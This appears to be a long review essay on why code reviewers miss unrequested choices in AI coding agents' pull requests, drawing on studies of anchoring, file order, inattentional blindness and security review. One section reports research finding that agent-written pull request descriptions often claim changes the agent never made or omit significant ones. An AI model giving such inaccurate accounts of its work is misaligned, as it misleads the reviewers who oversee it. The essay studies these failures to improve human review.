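A number can have this effect even if people see it only before the code. In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022) ran an online experiment with 206 students and 50 professionals. Some participants read in the task description that an expert system had rated the code 3 out of 10 for difficulty, others read that the rating was 8, and the rest saw no rating. Students who read the harder of two pieces of code rated it 4.67 on average if they had seen the 3, 5.25 if they had seen no rating and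 6.22 if they had seen the 8.

The pattern was less clear for the easier code, which students rated highest when they had no hint. Across the whole experiment, the hint had a statistically significant effect, but the actual difficulty of the code mattered considerably more. Professionals showed no sign of resisting the hint better than students, although some groups of professionals were very small.

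In both experiments, participants had some reason to believe the number. The 2022 description attributed it to an expert system, and in the 2020 experiment, if students asked about the metric, the instructor told them that experts had developed it. Giving weight to an apparently expert opinion is not obviously a mistake, so the ratings may partly reflect ordinary trust.

Reviewers of scientific papers did not show the same effect in a randomised trial. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested whether reviewers stick too closely to their first score after learning that it rested on a mistake. They had 108 researchers in computing fields, all with a PhD or working toward one, review the same invented paper online.

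An animated figure showed the paper's main result. The control group saw the animation, which ended with a large improvement over the baseline. For the experimental group, the figure was stuck on its first frame and showed an improvement of less than 2%. After these participants submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise their scores. Because the fault was nobody's mistake, reviewers had no reason to hold it against the paper's authors.

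| Average score | Experimental group, frozen figure | Experimental group, after the correction | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation of the evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

If the reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below the control group's. Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of this, either overall or for the evaluation score, which the figure affected most directly.

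The trial does not rule out anchoring. The frozen figure lowered the overall score by only about half a point, so anchoring had little room to show, and a trial of this size could have missed a modest effect. The 26 reviewers who said they were not confident gave revised scores about half a point below the control group's, but that group is too small to conclude much.

The trial also differed from the experiments on code. Its reviewers formed the first score themselves and then received clear evidence against it, while the people rating code received a number from someone else and no evidence that it was wrong. A pull request is more like the experiments on code, because the reviewer did not write the description and nothing on the page corrects it. So a description that calls a change simple will probably make it seem simpler. There is much less reason to think the description makes reviewers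 miss things, because the made-up score did not affect the students' answers about what the code did.

### What descriptions leave out

A description can also mislead reviewers because it is wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They calculated a score from three signals:

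- whether the length of the description was in proportion to the amount of changed code,
- whether the types of files it mentioned, such as tests, had actually changed, and
- whether its wording suited the type of task, such as fixing a bug.

By this measure, 406 of the descriptions (1.7%) were highly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers checked 600 pull requests by hand and found that the score had missed 45% of the clear mismatches and that 26% of the mismatches it flagged were false alarms. The true rate is therefore probably somewhat higher, but still low.

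The researchers also classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions they had judged by hand to be partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes, especially when the task was to restructure existing code, and 18.8% contained only generic or unfinished text.

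Checking a change against its description is a good way to catch work the agent claimed but didn't do, such as new tests that don't exist. But a reviewer can find everything the description lists and still not know about significant changes it leaves out.

Developers accepted only 28.3% of pull requests with highly inconsistent descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the others, but this gap may not mean that reviewers are good at spotting inconsistency. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and developers accepted just 3.4% of Copilot's. Many of these may have been abandoned drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for highly inconsistent pull requests and 82% for the others. Gong and colleagues also note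 that they cannot tell from their data whether the mismatch caused the rejections.

Other comparisons suggest that agents describe their work about as well as people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions are consistently close in meaning to their diffs. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Agents' messages about individual commits (the saved steps that make up a change) scored 0.72 for similarity, while people's scored 0.68. Agents' descriptions of the whole pull request matched the commits slightly less well than people's did, scoring 0.86 to people's 0.88.

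These similarity scores show that a description is on the right topic, but they are a crude way to find specific errors. Gong and colleagues also tried a language model that compares meanings. It flagged 60% of the pull requests, but in the sample they had checked by hand, only 8% of its flags were correct.

More importantly, a description can leave out a silent decision and still pass all of these tests. "Adds a button that lets customers download their order history as a CSV file" is true, fits the task and closely matches the code in meaning, but it doesn't mention the 10,000 rows. The low rate of inconsistent descriptions is therefore no evidence that silent decisions are rare. To measure how many choices descriptions omit, researchers would have to list the decisions in each change and look for each one in the description, as Balaji and colleagues did for data analyses.

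### The order of the files

Tools such as GitHub list changed files alphabetically. In the CSV change, "orders/export.py" would come before "shared/dates.py", so a reviewer who starts at the top reads the new export code first and reaches the rewritten date function with less time and energy left.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined whether a file's position in the list affects how it is reviewed. They first analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files near the top received more comments than files near the bottom, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests. The difference could still have other explanations, such as important files tending to have names early in the alphabet.

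They then ran an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Everyone reviewed the same five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants. One bug was in code that calculated discounts, which left out membership level 2 even though the documentation said customers at levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the United Kingdom.

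| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing discount for level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The share of participants who found the discount bug fell from 61% to 36% when its file came last, which lowered the odds (the ratio of finders to non-finders) by 64%. The difference for the "break" statement went in the same direction but could easily be due to chance. Participants also had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes, compared with 6.1 for the last.

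The discount bug contradicted a comment in the same file, so it was easier to recognise as a mistake than most silent decisions. A reviewer only had to compare the code with the comment above it, but most of those who reached it last missed it. A rewritten date function near the end of a long list might be even harder to spot, because it can work well without contradicting anything.

When asked, about three quarters of the participants said the position of the bugs had not affected their results. Developers are more worried when asked about order in general. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) summarises a survey of 1,355 developers in which 63.9% were concerned or unsure about whether the default order makes them miss bugs, and only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best.

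Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which 44.6% of reviewers did not review files in alphabetical order, often starting instead with the largest edits, the tests or the files connected to the description. Starting with the files connected to the description is a sensible way to understand a change, but it again puts the requested items first and leaves files such as the one containing the shared date function for later.

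If reviewers pay less attention to later files, they should miss more bugs in them. Rahman and colleagues tested this on 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that touched it contained a bug fix to that file. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth position.

This is at most weak evidence that order matters in practice. The effect is very small by the usual statistical standards and reached significance largely because the sample was so big. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in commit messages, and the next fix to a file may have nothing to do with the earlier change. More than half of all files counted as having a missed bug, which suggests that the measure is far too broad. A file's position is also hard to separate from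 the size of the change, since only a change with at least 30 files has a thirtieth file. Rahman and colleagues present their results as associations and do not claim that alphabetical order causes bugs.

The number of files was more clearly related to attention. Each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds of any given file receiving a comment. However, comments are not a reliable sign of successful review. Files that later needed a bug fix had been slightly more likely to receive comments than other files, perhaps because reviewers could tell that the code was difficult but did not find all its problems.

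Instead of listing files alphabetically, a review tool can let the change's author choose the order. *Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that leads the reviewer through a change with the author's explanations before the review begins. In a first test, all three users followed the guide without skipping any part of the change, but the researchers noted that it could bias the reviewer's comments. That risk seems greater if a coding agent writes the guide. The agent might explain what the new function in "shared/dates.py" does without mentioning that the export did not need it.

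### What an earlier comment adds

Reviewers often see what other reviewers have already written. When Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) designed the experiment with 85 developers in *Primers or Reminders?*, they expected existing comments to narrow reviewers' attention, so that someone who read a comment about one type of bug would look for more of the same and overlook the rest.

Each developer reviewed one of two short Java changes. Both contained two bugs of one type and one of another. Some developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs, and the others saw no comments. The researchers recorded who found the second bug of that type and who found the different one.

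In the first change, the comment was about a crash that would occur if another part of the program called the method with a missing value. Reviewers rarely check for this because they assume the calling code handles it. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second such bug, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. Developers who missed the bug without a comment said they had been concentrating on the logic, or that they generally don't check for missing values.

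In the second change, the comment was about a type of bug that reviewers normally look for, and it had no detectable effect on whether developers found the other bug of that type. Spadini and colleagues conclude that a comment reminds reviewers of something they would otherwise forget, but adds little if they would have checked for it anyway.

The researchers found that developers who saw a comment about one bug were not significantly less likely to find a different bug in either change. In the first change, 14 of the 21 developers who had seen the comment found the different bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who had not. That difference could be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a real effect. The researchers had also told everyone to look only for bugs and ignore design, so the experiment cannot show whether a comment about a bug distracts people from choices that work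 but that nobody requested.

Reviewers may not think to check for silent decisions, just as they may not think to check for missing values. A comment such as "Nobody asked for this 10,000-row limit. Do we want it?" might therefore lead the next reviewer to question the email addresses too. But this connection is harder to make than the one in the experiment, because two missing-value bugs look alike in the code, while a row limit and a column of email addresses have little in common except that the request mentioned neither.

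Most of the agents' pull requests that people reviewed in Duma and colleagues' data also had an AI reviewer, so the earlier comments on such a pull request may well come from another AI. If that AI comments on bugs, its comments will mostly remind people about bugs, many of which they would have looked for anyway. An AI reviewer that instead pointed out one choice that was not in the request would be closer to the comment that worked in the experiment, but no one has tested whether people would then find the other choices themselves.

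## What psychology says about missing things one is not looking for

Psychologists have spent decades studying why people miss things in plain view. Most of their experiments use videos, photographs or medical scans, not code. Several of their explanations could apply to a reviewer who reads past the row cap, but they differ on what would have made the reviewer notice it.

### Unexpected objects

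*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something clearly visible while paying attention to something else. The best-known demonstration is *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), in which 192 people, almost all students, watched a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs. Each viewer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit spent five seconds walking through the game. The researchers then asked viewers whether they had noticed anything unusual, and followed up with increasingly direct questions.

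Overall, 46% of viewers had not noticed the intruder. A harder counting task made this more likely: 64% noticed when they simply counted passes, but only 45% when they had to count bounce passes and aerial passes separately. The gorilla was black, and 58% of those watching the team in black noticed it, compared with 27% of those watching the team in white. Noticing had little to do with counting badly, so the people who saw the intruder were not just the ones who neglected their task. (In the most famous version, the gorilla stops and thumps its chest. Simons and Chabris tried that version on only 12 people, and half of them noticed.)

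If code review works the same way, reviewers should miss more silent decisions when the requested items are hard to check. They should also notice the row cap more easily than the rewritten date function, because the row cap is part of the export code they are examining.

Experts also miss things they are not looking for. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, round, white spots that can be a sign of cancer. The last set included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists failed to report it. Eye tracking showed that these 20 had almost always looked at or near it (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022, *Normal blindness*). So a reviewer may look at a line of code without thinking about the choice in it.

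A gorilla has no medical significance, though, so a radiologist who ignores one has arguably done nothing wrong. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of the research, found only five studies of the phenomenon in radiology, and some of them used objects that a radiologist should report. In one of these, *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams and colleagues (2021) had 50 radiologists search chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a breast mass about 9 cm across, which 66% of them missed. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass.

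This is the best evidence from outside software for the causal claim, because a narrower task made professionals miss something important that most of them could evidently recognise. However, the two groups took part in separate studies and may have differed in other ways. Radiologists also know what a breast mass looks like, whereas a reviewer may look at a line of code without realising that it contains a choice.

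Expertise has mixed effects. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* cites studies in which it helped: skilled basketball players noticed the gorilla in the video more often than novices, and four radiologists saw the one in the scan while no novices did. But when the researchers hid a large gorilla in a fingerprint, professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss it, probably because they had learned to ignore irrelevant detail. In the study by Williams and colleagues, experience did not predict who missed the breast mass. An experienced code reviewer may likewise save time by skimming the parts of a diff that are usually safe, but miss the row cap if it is in one of them.

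Knowing about the phenomenon may not help much either. In Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes a 2010 sequel whose viewers expected a gorilla. They saw it, but were so busy watching for it that they missed other unexpected events. A team that has had trouble with a row limit might similarly start looking for row limits and keep missing time zones.

Psychologists still disagree about what people experience when they miss something. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) reports on new work that found some awareness of the missed object even in people who say they saw nothing. This disagreement matters less for code review, because a reviewer who dimly notices the cap but doesn't comment on it has still let it through.

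### Named targets and general ones

People who watch the gorilla video do not know that there is anything else to look for. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) point out in *How did I miss that?* that the effect goes away if someone tells viewers to count passes and also watch for a gorilla. They were interested in a more persistent problem, which occurs in radiology. A doctor may ask a radiologist to check a scan for pneumonia, but the radiologist is also expected to report anything else of medical importance, such as a broken rib or signs of cancer. Radiologists miss some of these *incidental findings* even though they know that looking for them is part of the job.

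Incidental findings also resemble silent decisions in being common and mostly harmless. Wolfe and colleagues cite a review in which 24% of a mixed collection of cases contained at least one. In a study of head scans from 5,800 people, about 10% had possible incidental findings and doctors followed up about 3%, most of which had no direct clinical consequences.

To study the problem in the laboratory, the researchers had 12 people memorise three specific objects from photographs (for example, a particular rabbit, truck and spoon) and three categories (for example, masks, furniture and plants). Participants had to score perfectly on a memory test before starting the search, so they knew what they were looking for. They then looked at hundreds of displays of 4, 8 or 16 objects and reported whether each contained any of the six targets.

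| How common the general targets were | Specific targets missed | General targets missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of all targets (first experiment) | 9% | 27% |
| One fifth of all targets (second experiment) | 5% | 37.5% |
| Four fifths of all targets (second experiment) | 17% | 14% |

This is the closest laboratory parallel to reviewing a change against a request. A reviewer also looks for a few precisely defined things, the requested items, and is expected more loosely to notice anything else that matters. Unlike the people who missed the gorilla, the participants had accepted both parts of the task, but they still missed over a third of the general targets when these were uncommon.

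But the gap between 9% and 27% overstates how much the specific targets interfered with finding the general ones. Judging that something is a piece of furniture takes longer than recognising one particular spoon, so people would miss some general targets anyway. A better comparison is with a condition in which participants searched for six categories and no specific objects. They missed general targets less often in that condition, but the difference fell just short of the researchers' strict threshold, which allowed for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0037, where they required 0.0033). With 12 participants, this is suggestive evidence that a list of specific items makes people worse at finding everything else.

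In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe and colleagues propose that when a person attends to an object, evidence builds up for each thing it might be until one possibility reaches a threshold. Evidence for "this spoon" reaches it quickly, evidence for "furniture" takes longer, and evidence for "something unspecified but interesting" takes longest. They also propose a kind of internal timer that ends the process if nothing reaches its threshold soon enough. In this account, people looking for specific targets learn to move on quickly because those targets are quick to identify, so the timer ends before the evidence for more general ones reaches its threshold.

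A reviewer can probably tell at a glance that a line helps build the CSV file. It takes longer to work out whether the line also contains a choice the shop's owner would care about, and by then the reviewer may be several lines further down. Applying the model to code is only an analogy, because the model describes events that last fractions of a second.

*Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) repeated the experiment with new participants and again found that people missed about 30% of the general targets. People who had only one specific object and one category to remember still missed 26%, so a full memory was not the reason. Participants also had little trouble recognising the general targets, identifying 98% of them when the researchers drew a red box around an object and asked whether it was a target.

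In another version, participants first answered whether the display contained a specific target and then whether it contained a general one. They still missed 35% of the general targets. They spent a little over two seconds on the first answer and about one second on the second, which suggests they did not seriously search again. Reviewers might likewise barely search before answering an "Anything else?" question at the end of a form. Only a checklist that required a separate answer for every target reduced the misses, to about 18%.

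### Stopping after a find

Finding one problem can make people miss the next one. Radiologists first noticed this in doctors who, having spotted one fracture in an image, were less likely to spot another. They called it *satisfaction of search*, on the theory that people are satisfied with their find and stop looking. Later research showed that people do not simply stop early, so some psychologists prefer the neutral name *subsequent search misses*.

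The laboratory version of the incidental finding problem provides little support for the idea that finding one problem makes a reviewer miss another, as when a code reviewer finds a bug in the export button and then misses the row cap. In their third experiment, Wolfe and colleagues included displays with both a specific target and a general one. If finding the specific target made participants miss the general one, they should have found both less often than their success with each type alone would predict. The prediction was 61.4%, and participants found both in 61.6% of these displays.

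When a display contained two general targets, participants found both 57% of the time, compared with a predicted 42%. Finding the first seems to have reminded them to look for more. Nartker and colleagues did observe the classic effect with two specific targets, but it was small, with the miss rate rising from 1.3% for one target to 4.5% for two.

Subsequent search misses may explain why a reviewer overlooks a second bug, but they don't explain well why a reviewer misses silent decisions. Finding one silent decision might even help a reviewer find another, much as a comment about a missing value helped the developers in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues.

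### Rare targets

People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search displays that somewhat resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Part of this effect comes from pressing the wrong button. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for tools among other objects in 1,400 displays. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without this key missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. For those with the key, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, which could have been chance. Participants had got so used to answering "no" that they sometimes did so just before they realised they had seen a tool.

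Later studies suggest that rarity also causes misses people cannot correct. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave people the same opportunity to correct their answers in a more realistic baggage task, but they still missed many rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted mammograms into the normal workload of expert readers, who missed 30% of the cancers. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that experts missed only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier study of radiologists that found no such effect. Mitroff later studied a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than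 0.15% of the time.

Accidental keypresses are probably not a major problem in code review, because a reviewer usually spends minutes on a change and can add a comment after thinking again. The part of the effect that remains when people can correct their responses is more relevant, but whether it applies depends on what counts as the target. Silent decisions are in almost every change, but consequential ones may be rare. A reviewer who has seen forty changes full of harmless unrequested choices will probably need more evidence before questioning a choice in the forty-first.

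Rarity could also make reviewers flag too much. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compares these misses with a tendency to widen a category as its members become rare. By that logic, reviewers who rarely see a consequential decision might start to object to trivial ones, such as button labels. This widening seems more likely for silent decisions than for tools in a suitcase, because the line between harmless and consequential choices is much less clear.

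### Alternatives that are not on the page

In all of these experiments, people missed something that was in front of them. A silent decision is only partly in front of the reviewer. The diff includes the line that limits the export to 10,000 rows, but that line is a decision only because the agent could have done something else, and the diff does not show the alternatives. To recognize the limit as a choice, the reviewer has to imagine an export with no limit, or one that warns customers when rows are missing.

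Some alternatives are easier to imagine than others. A reviewer who sees a round number can easily wonder why it isn't higher. The treatment of cancelled orders is harder to notice, because the agent included them by not writing a condition to exclude them. The line that fetches the orders looks complete, so the reviewer has to think of the missing condition before they can question it.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied how well people notice missing possibilities. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs showed why a car might not start and had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases in which a car would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Some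 saw a tree with three branches removed.

People who saw the full tree assigned about 8 cases in 100 to "all other problems" and 39 to the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism combined. If the participants who saw the tree without those three branches had noticed the gap, they would have assigned about 47 to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14. Experienced mechanics also failed to make up the difference, although they surely knew about ignition systems.

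When the researchers split one of the remaining branches into two, people also considered that type of problem more important. Similarly, a pull request description that gives the export button three bullet points might make the button seem like a larger share of the change.

In a later experiment, Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations:

- *Availability*: causes that are not listed do not come to mind.
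- *Ambiguity*: people are unsure where the missing causes belong and count some of them under the remaining branches.
- *Credibility*: people assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

Availability turned out to be the main reason. If the same is true of code review, warning reviewers that an agent's description may be incomplete will not help much, because they still won't know what is missing. Knowing the subject probably helps more. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about it were more accurate when branches were missing, but they still did not adjust fully. A reviewer who has built exports before is more likely to think of time zones, and one who knows the shop's accountant is more likely to see why they matter.

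The parallel is limited because the participants were estimating frequencies, not looking for mistakes, and nobody would have suffered if they were wrong. But the tree had a branch labelled "all other problems", which reminded them that other causes existed, and many pull requests have no such reminder.

### Tests that cannot fail

A reviewer who tries out the export is testing the hypothesis that the change does what the developer asked. Psychologists often study hypothesis testing with a puzzle by Peter Wason. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and participants try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guess that the numbers must go up by two. They propose 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits the rule and become more confident. But the rule is that the numbers increase, which they could have discovered by trying 1, 5, 20.

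Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that such people are using a *positive test strategy*, which means testing cases in which they expect the answer to be yes, and are not necessarily trying to protect their guess. This is often a good way to find errors, but whether it works depends on how the guess and the truth overlap. In Wason's puzzle, every set that goes up by two also increases, so no positive test can expose the mistake.

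The same reasoning explains why trying the requested features exposes some silent decisions but not others. Let *R* be everything the request calls for and *P* everything the program does. A positive test picks something from *R* and checks whether it is in *P*.

- A substitution leaves something in *R* that is not in *P*, such as an export of 14,000 orders, so a positive test can expose it.
- An addition puts something in *P* that is not in *R*, such as the new library or the rewritten date function. Positive tests never pick anything from outside *R*, so they can all succeed without exposing it.
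- A gap means that *R* does not specify which of several results is right. The reviewer may see a cancelled order in the file, but the request provides no reason to call it an error.

Testing only what the request mentions is therefore a strategy that works well for finding broken features, not a sign of carelessness. But some additions will pass however thoroughly reviewers apply it. They can catch an addition that breaks a requested feature, because it also removes something from *P*.

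### From pictures to code

Visual search has a definite target. Everyone agrees that a chair is furniture, and people who missed the chair recognise it as soon as someone draws a box around it. To raise a silent decision, a reviewer has to read the line, recognise that it contains a choice and judge that the requester might care. The search experiments mostly test whether people notice and identify an object, so they provide little information about how well people judge what a requester wants.

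Wolfe and colleagues leave open whether their task is a good model of the problem even in radiology. *Normal blindness* extends the same account to typos that authors miss in their own papers, which is closer to reading code. But a misspelled word is visibly wrong, whereas a date in UTC looks right and works.

Radiologists and programmers also differ in training. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists learn to detect incidental findings and may have search strategies designed for them. Few programmers have been similarly trained to spot choices that nobody requested, so they might do worse than the radiologists. But programmers can take more time, run the program and ask the author.

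Finally, a missing comment does not prove that the reviewer missed anything. Radiologists debate how many incidental findings to report, because reporting a harmless one can cause worry and unnecessary treatment. A code reviewer may see the row cap, consider it sensible and say nothing. An experiment that counts only comments would record this as a miss.

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same review, but not all of them support the causal claim. Rare targets and unlisted alternatives would lead to misses even if the reviewer had never seen the request. The prediction about specific and general targets tests the request's influence most directly. All the predictions below assume that reviewers have equal time.

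| Explanation | What an experimenter could vary | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inattentional blindness | The difficulty of checking the requested items | Reviewers miss more silent decisions when checking is harder, unless they know to expect some |
| Specific and general targets | Whether reviewers have a list of requested items | Reviewers with the list miss more, even if both groups know to look for silent decisions |
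| Subsequent search misses | Whether the change contains an obvious bug | Reviewers who find the bug miss more silent decisions than those whose change had no bug |
| Rare targets | How many earlier changes contained a consequential silent decision | Reviewers find the same decision more often if they have recently seen many others |
| Unlisted alternatives | Whether reviewers see a highlighted line alone or with an alternative | Highlighting the line helps little, and showing what the agent could have done instead helps a lot |
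| Positive testing | The size of the test account | An account with 14,000 orders exposes the row cap but not the new library |

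## What reviewers catch and miss in practice

Researchers can count what a reviewer missed only if they know what there was to find, so in experiments they plant flaws in the code. Records of real reviews cover far more code under more realistic conditions, but they contain only what reviewers chose to write down. Experimenters have mostly planted bugs and security flaws rather than silent decisions, and nobody marks the silent decisions in real changes, so all of this evidence bears somewhat indirectly on the thesis.

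### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. The researchers said they were looking for ways to improve code review and did not mention security.

For 80 participants, the change was open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input and the program runs them. For the other 66, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from trusting user input, and both are easy to fix. But the unchecked number looks like ordinary code, while SQL injection has a pattern that security textbooks teach.

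After the review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind or where. Anyone who had not found it could look again.

| Flaw | Found in the first review | Found only after the warning | Never found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the remaining 28 (46%) | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the remaining 52 (13%) | 45 |

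Thirteen people found the SQL injection vulnerability on the second look, after being told only that there was a vulnerability somewhere. They must have known about SQL injection already, so a lack of skill cannot explain why they missed it the first time. Their most common explanation was that they had needed a reminder to think about security. A participant who reviewed code with the other flaw wrote that "in the second review I was actively looking for security flaws".

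A reviewer who still misses the flaw after the warning may lack the knowledge to spot it, or may have looked in the wrong place. Several reviewers who never found the unchecked number had found an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, and mistook it for the vulnerability.

The experiment had no group that reviewed the code again without a warning, so some participants might have found the flaw just by rereading. The ordinary bug provides a partial check, because 76 participants found it in the first review and nobody found it in the second. Rereading alone seems to help little, though participants looking for a security flaw may have ignored other bugs. A few participants also said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but weren't confident enough to report it until the warning.

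*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem of the second look by giving different people different instructions from the start. The study randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups, who all reviewed the same 160-line change for registering users of a web service. The change had two flaws. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. The program also scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

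One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. One of these three also received a general checklist of 22 questions, and another received a checklist with only the seven questions relevant to this change. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
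| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The paper describes the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Because reviewers were randomly assigned to groups, differences in skill are unlikely to explain the rise from 3% to 46%. Nobody told the instructed reviewers that the code contained a flaw, so a team could give the same instruction before every review.

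Skill still mattered. In the group without instructions, most people who missed the password in the log said they had been focusing on something other than security, but most who missed MD5 said they didn't know enough. One participant with a checklist had considered MD5 and thought it "was a good choice". A reviewer could likewise consider the time zone in the CSV export, decide that UTC is good practice and approve it without knowing about the accountant.

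The checklists surprisingly added no measurable benefit, even though a checklist did reduce misses in visual search experiments by Nartker and colleagues. The tool Braz and colleagues used even warned participants about unanswered questions. But some participants read the checklist only after finishing the review, and a few ignored it. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

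Both experiments show that reviewers overlook serious problems they would have recognised if they had been looking for them. This supports an important part of the thesis, but it does not show that a request determines what reviewers look for. The participants who missed the flaws said they had been checking the code's structure, readability or correctness, which reviewers habitually check in any change. They did not mention checking the code against a list of requirements.

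The unchecked number is probably more like a typical silent decision than SQL injection is. It has no well-known pattern, and the programmer left out a condition, as with the cancelled orders in the export. The warning helped only 13% of the people who had missed the unchecked number. A general reminder to look for unrequested choices might therefore work well for a round number such as 10,000 but poorly for choices that look like ordinary code.

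### Missing, wrong and extra

Reviewers have had a word for unrequested work, "extra", for half a century. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described a formal review process at IBM in which about four people examined a program together. One explained the design in their own words, covering every branch of the logic at least once, while the others looked for errors. A moderator recorded each error's type, its severity and whether something was missing, wrong or extra.

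Extras correspond roughly to additions, and they seem to have been a minor concern. Fagan's sample checklist for inspecting the logic of a design has 14 questions about missing things, four about wrong things and one about whether every part of the design is necessary. In a sample list of seven errors from one code inspection, five are classed as wrong, one as missing and one as extra. The extra is a redundant check for a space, which the inspectors rated as minor.

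A sample checklist and seven errors are not enough to estimate how common extras were. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. If inspectors recorded few extras, the programs may have contained few, or nobody may have been looking for them.

Fagan's inspection process probably overlooked some silent decisions. Fagan defined an error as a condition that causes a malfunction or prevents the program from achieving expected or specified results. A feature that nobody requested but that works properly does neither, so an inspector had no obvious reason to report it. Inspectors also had instructions not to evaluate alternative designs during the meeting, and a silent decision is a choice among alternatives.

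The process could also reinforce its own priorities. Before an inspection, the team studied a ranking of errors from recent inspections so it could concentrate on the most common types. If inspectors rarely recorded extras, extras would rank low, and the next team would have less reason to look for them.

Fagan's measure of an inspection's success also left out unneeded features that worked. He divided the errors an inspection found by the total in the program, which in practice means the errors anybody ever found. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program caught 82% of the errors. Testing before the acceptance test caught the other 18%, and no more appeared in the acceptance test or the first six months of use. That is an excellent result for errors that make a program fail, but an unneeded feature that worked could have been in the program the whole time without affecting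 the 82%.

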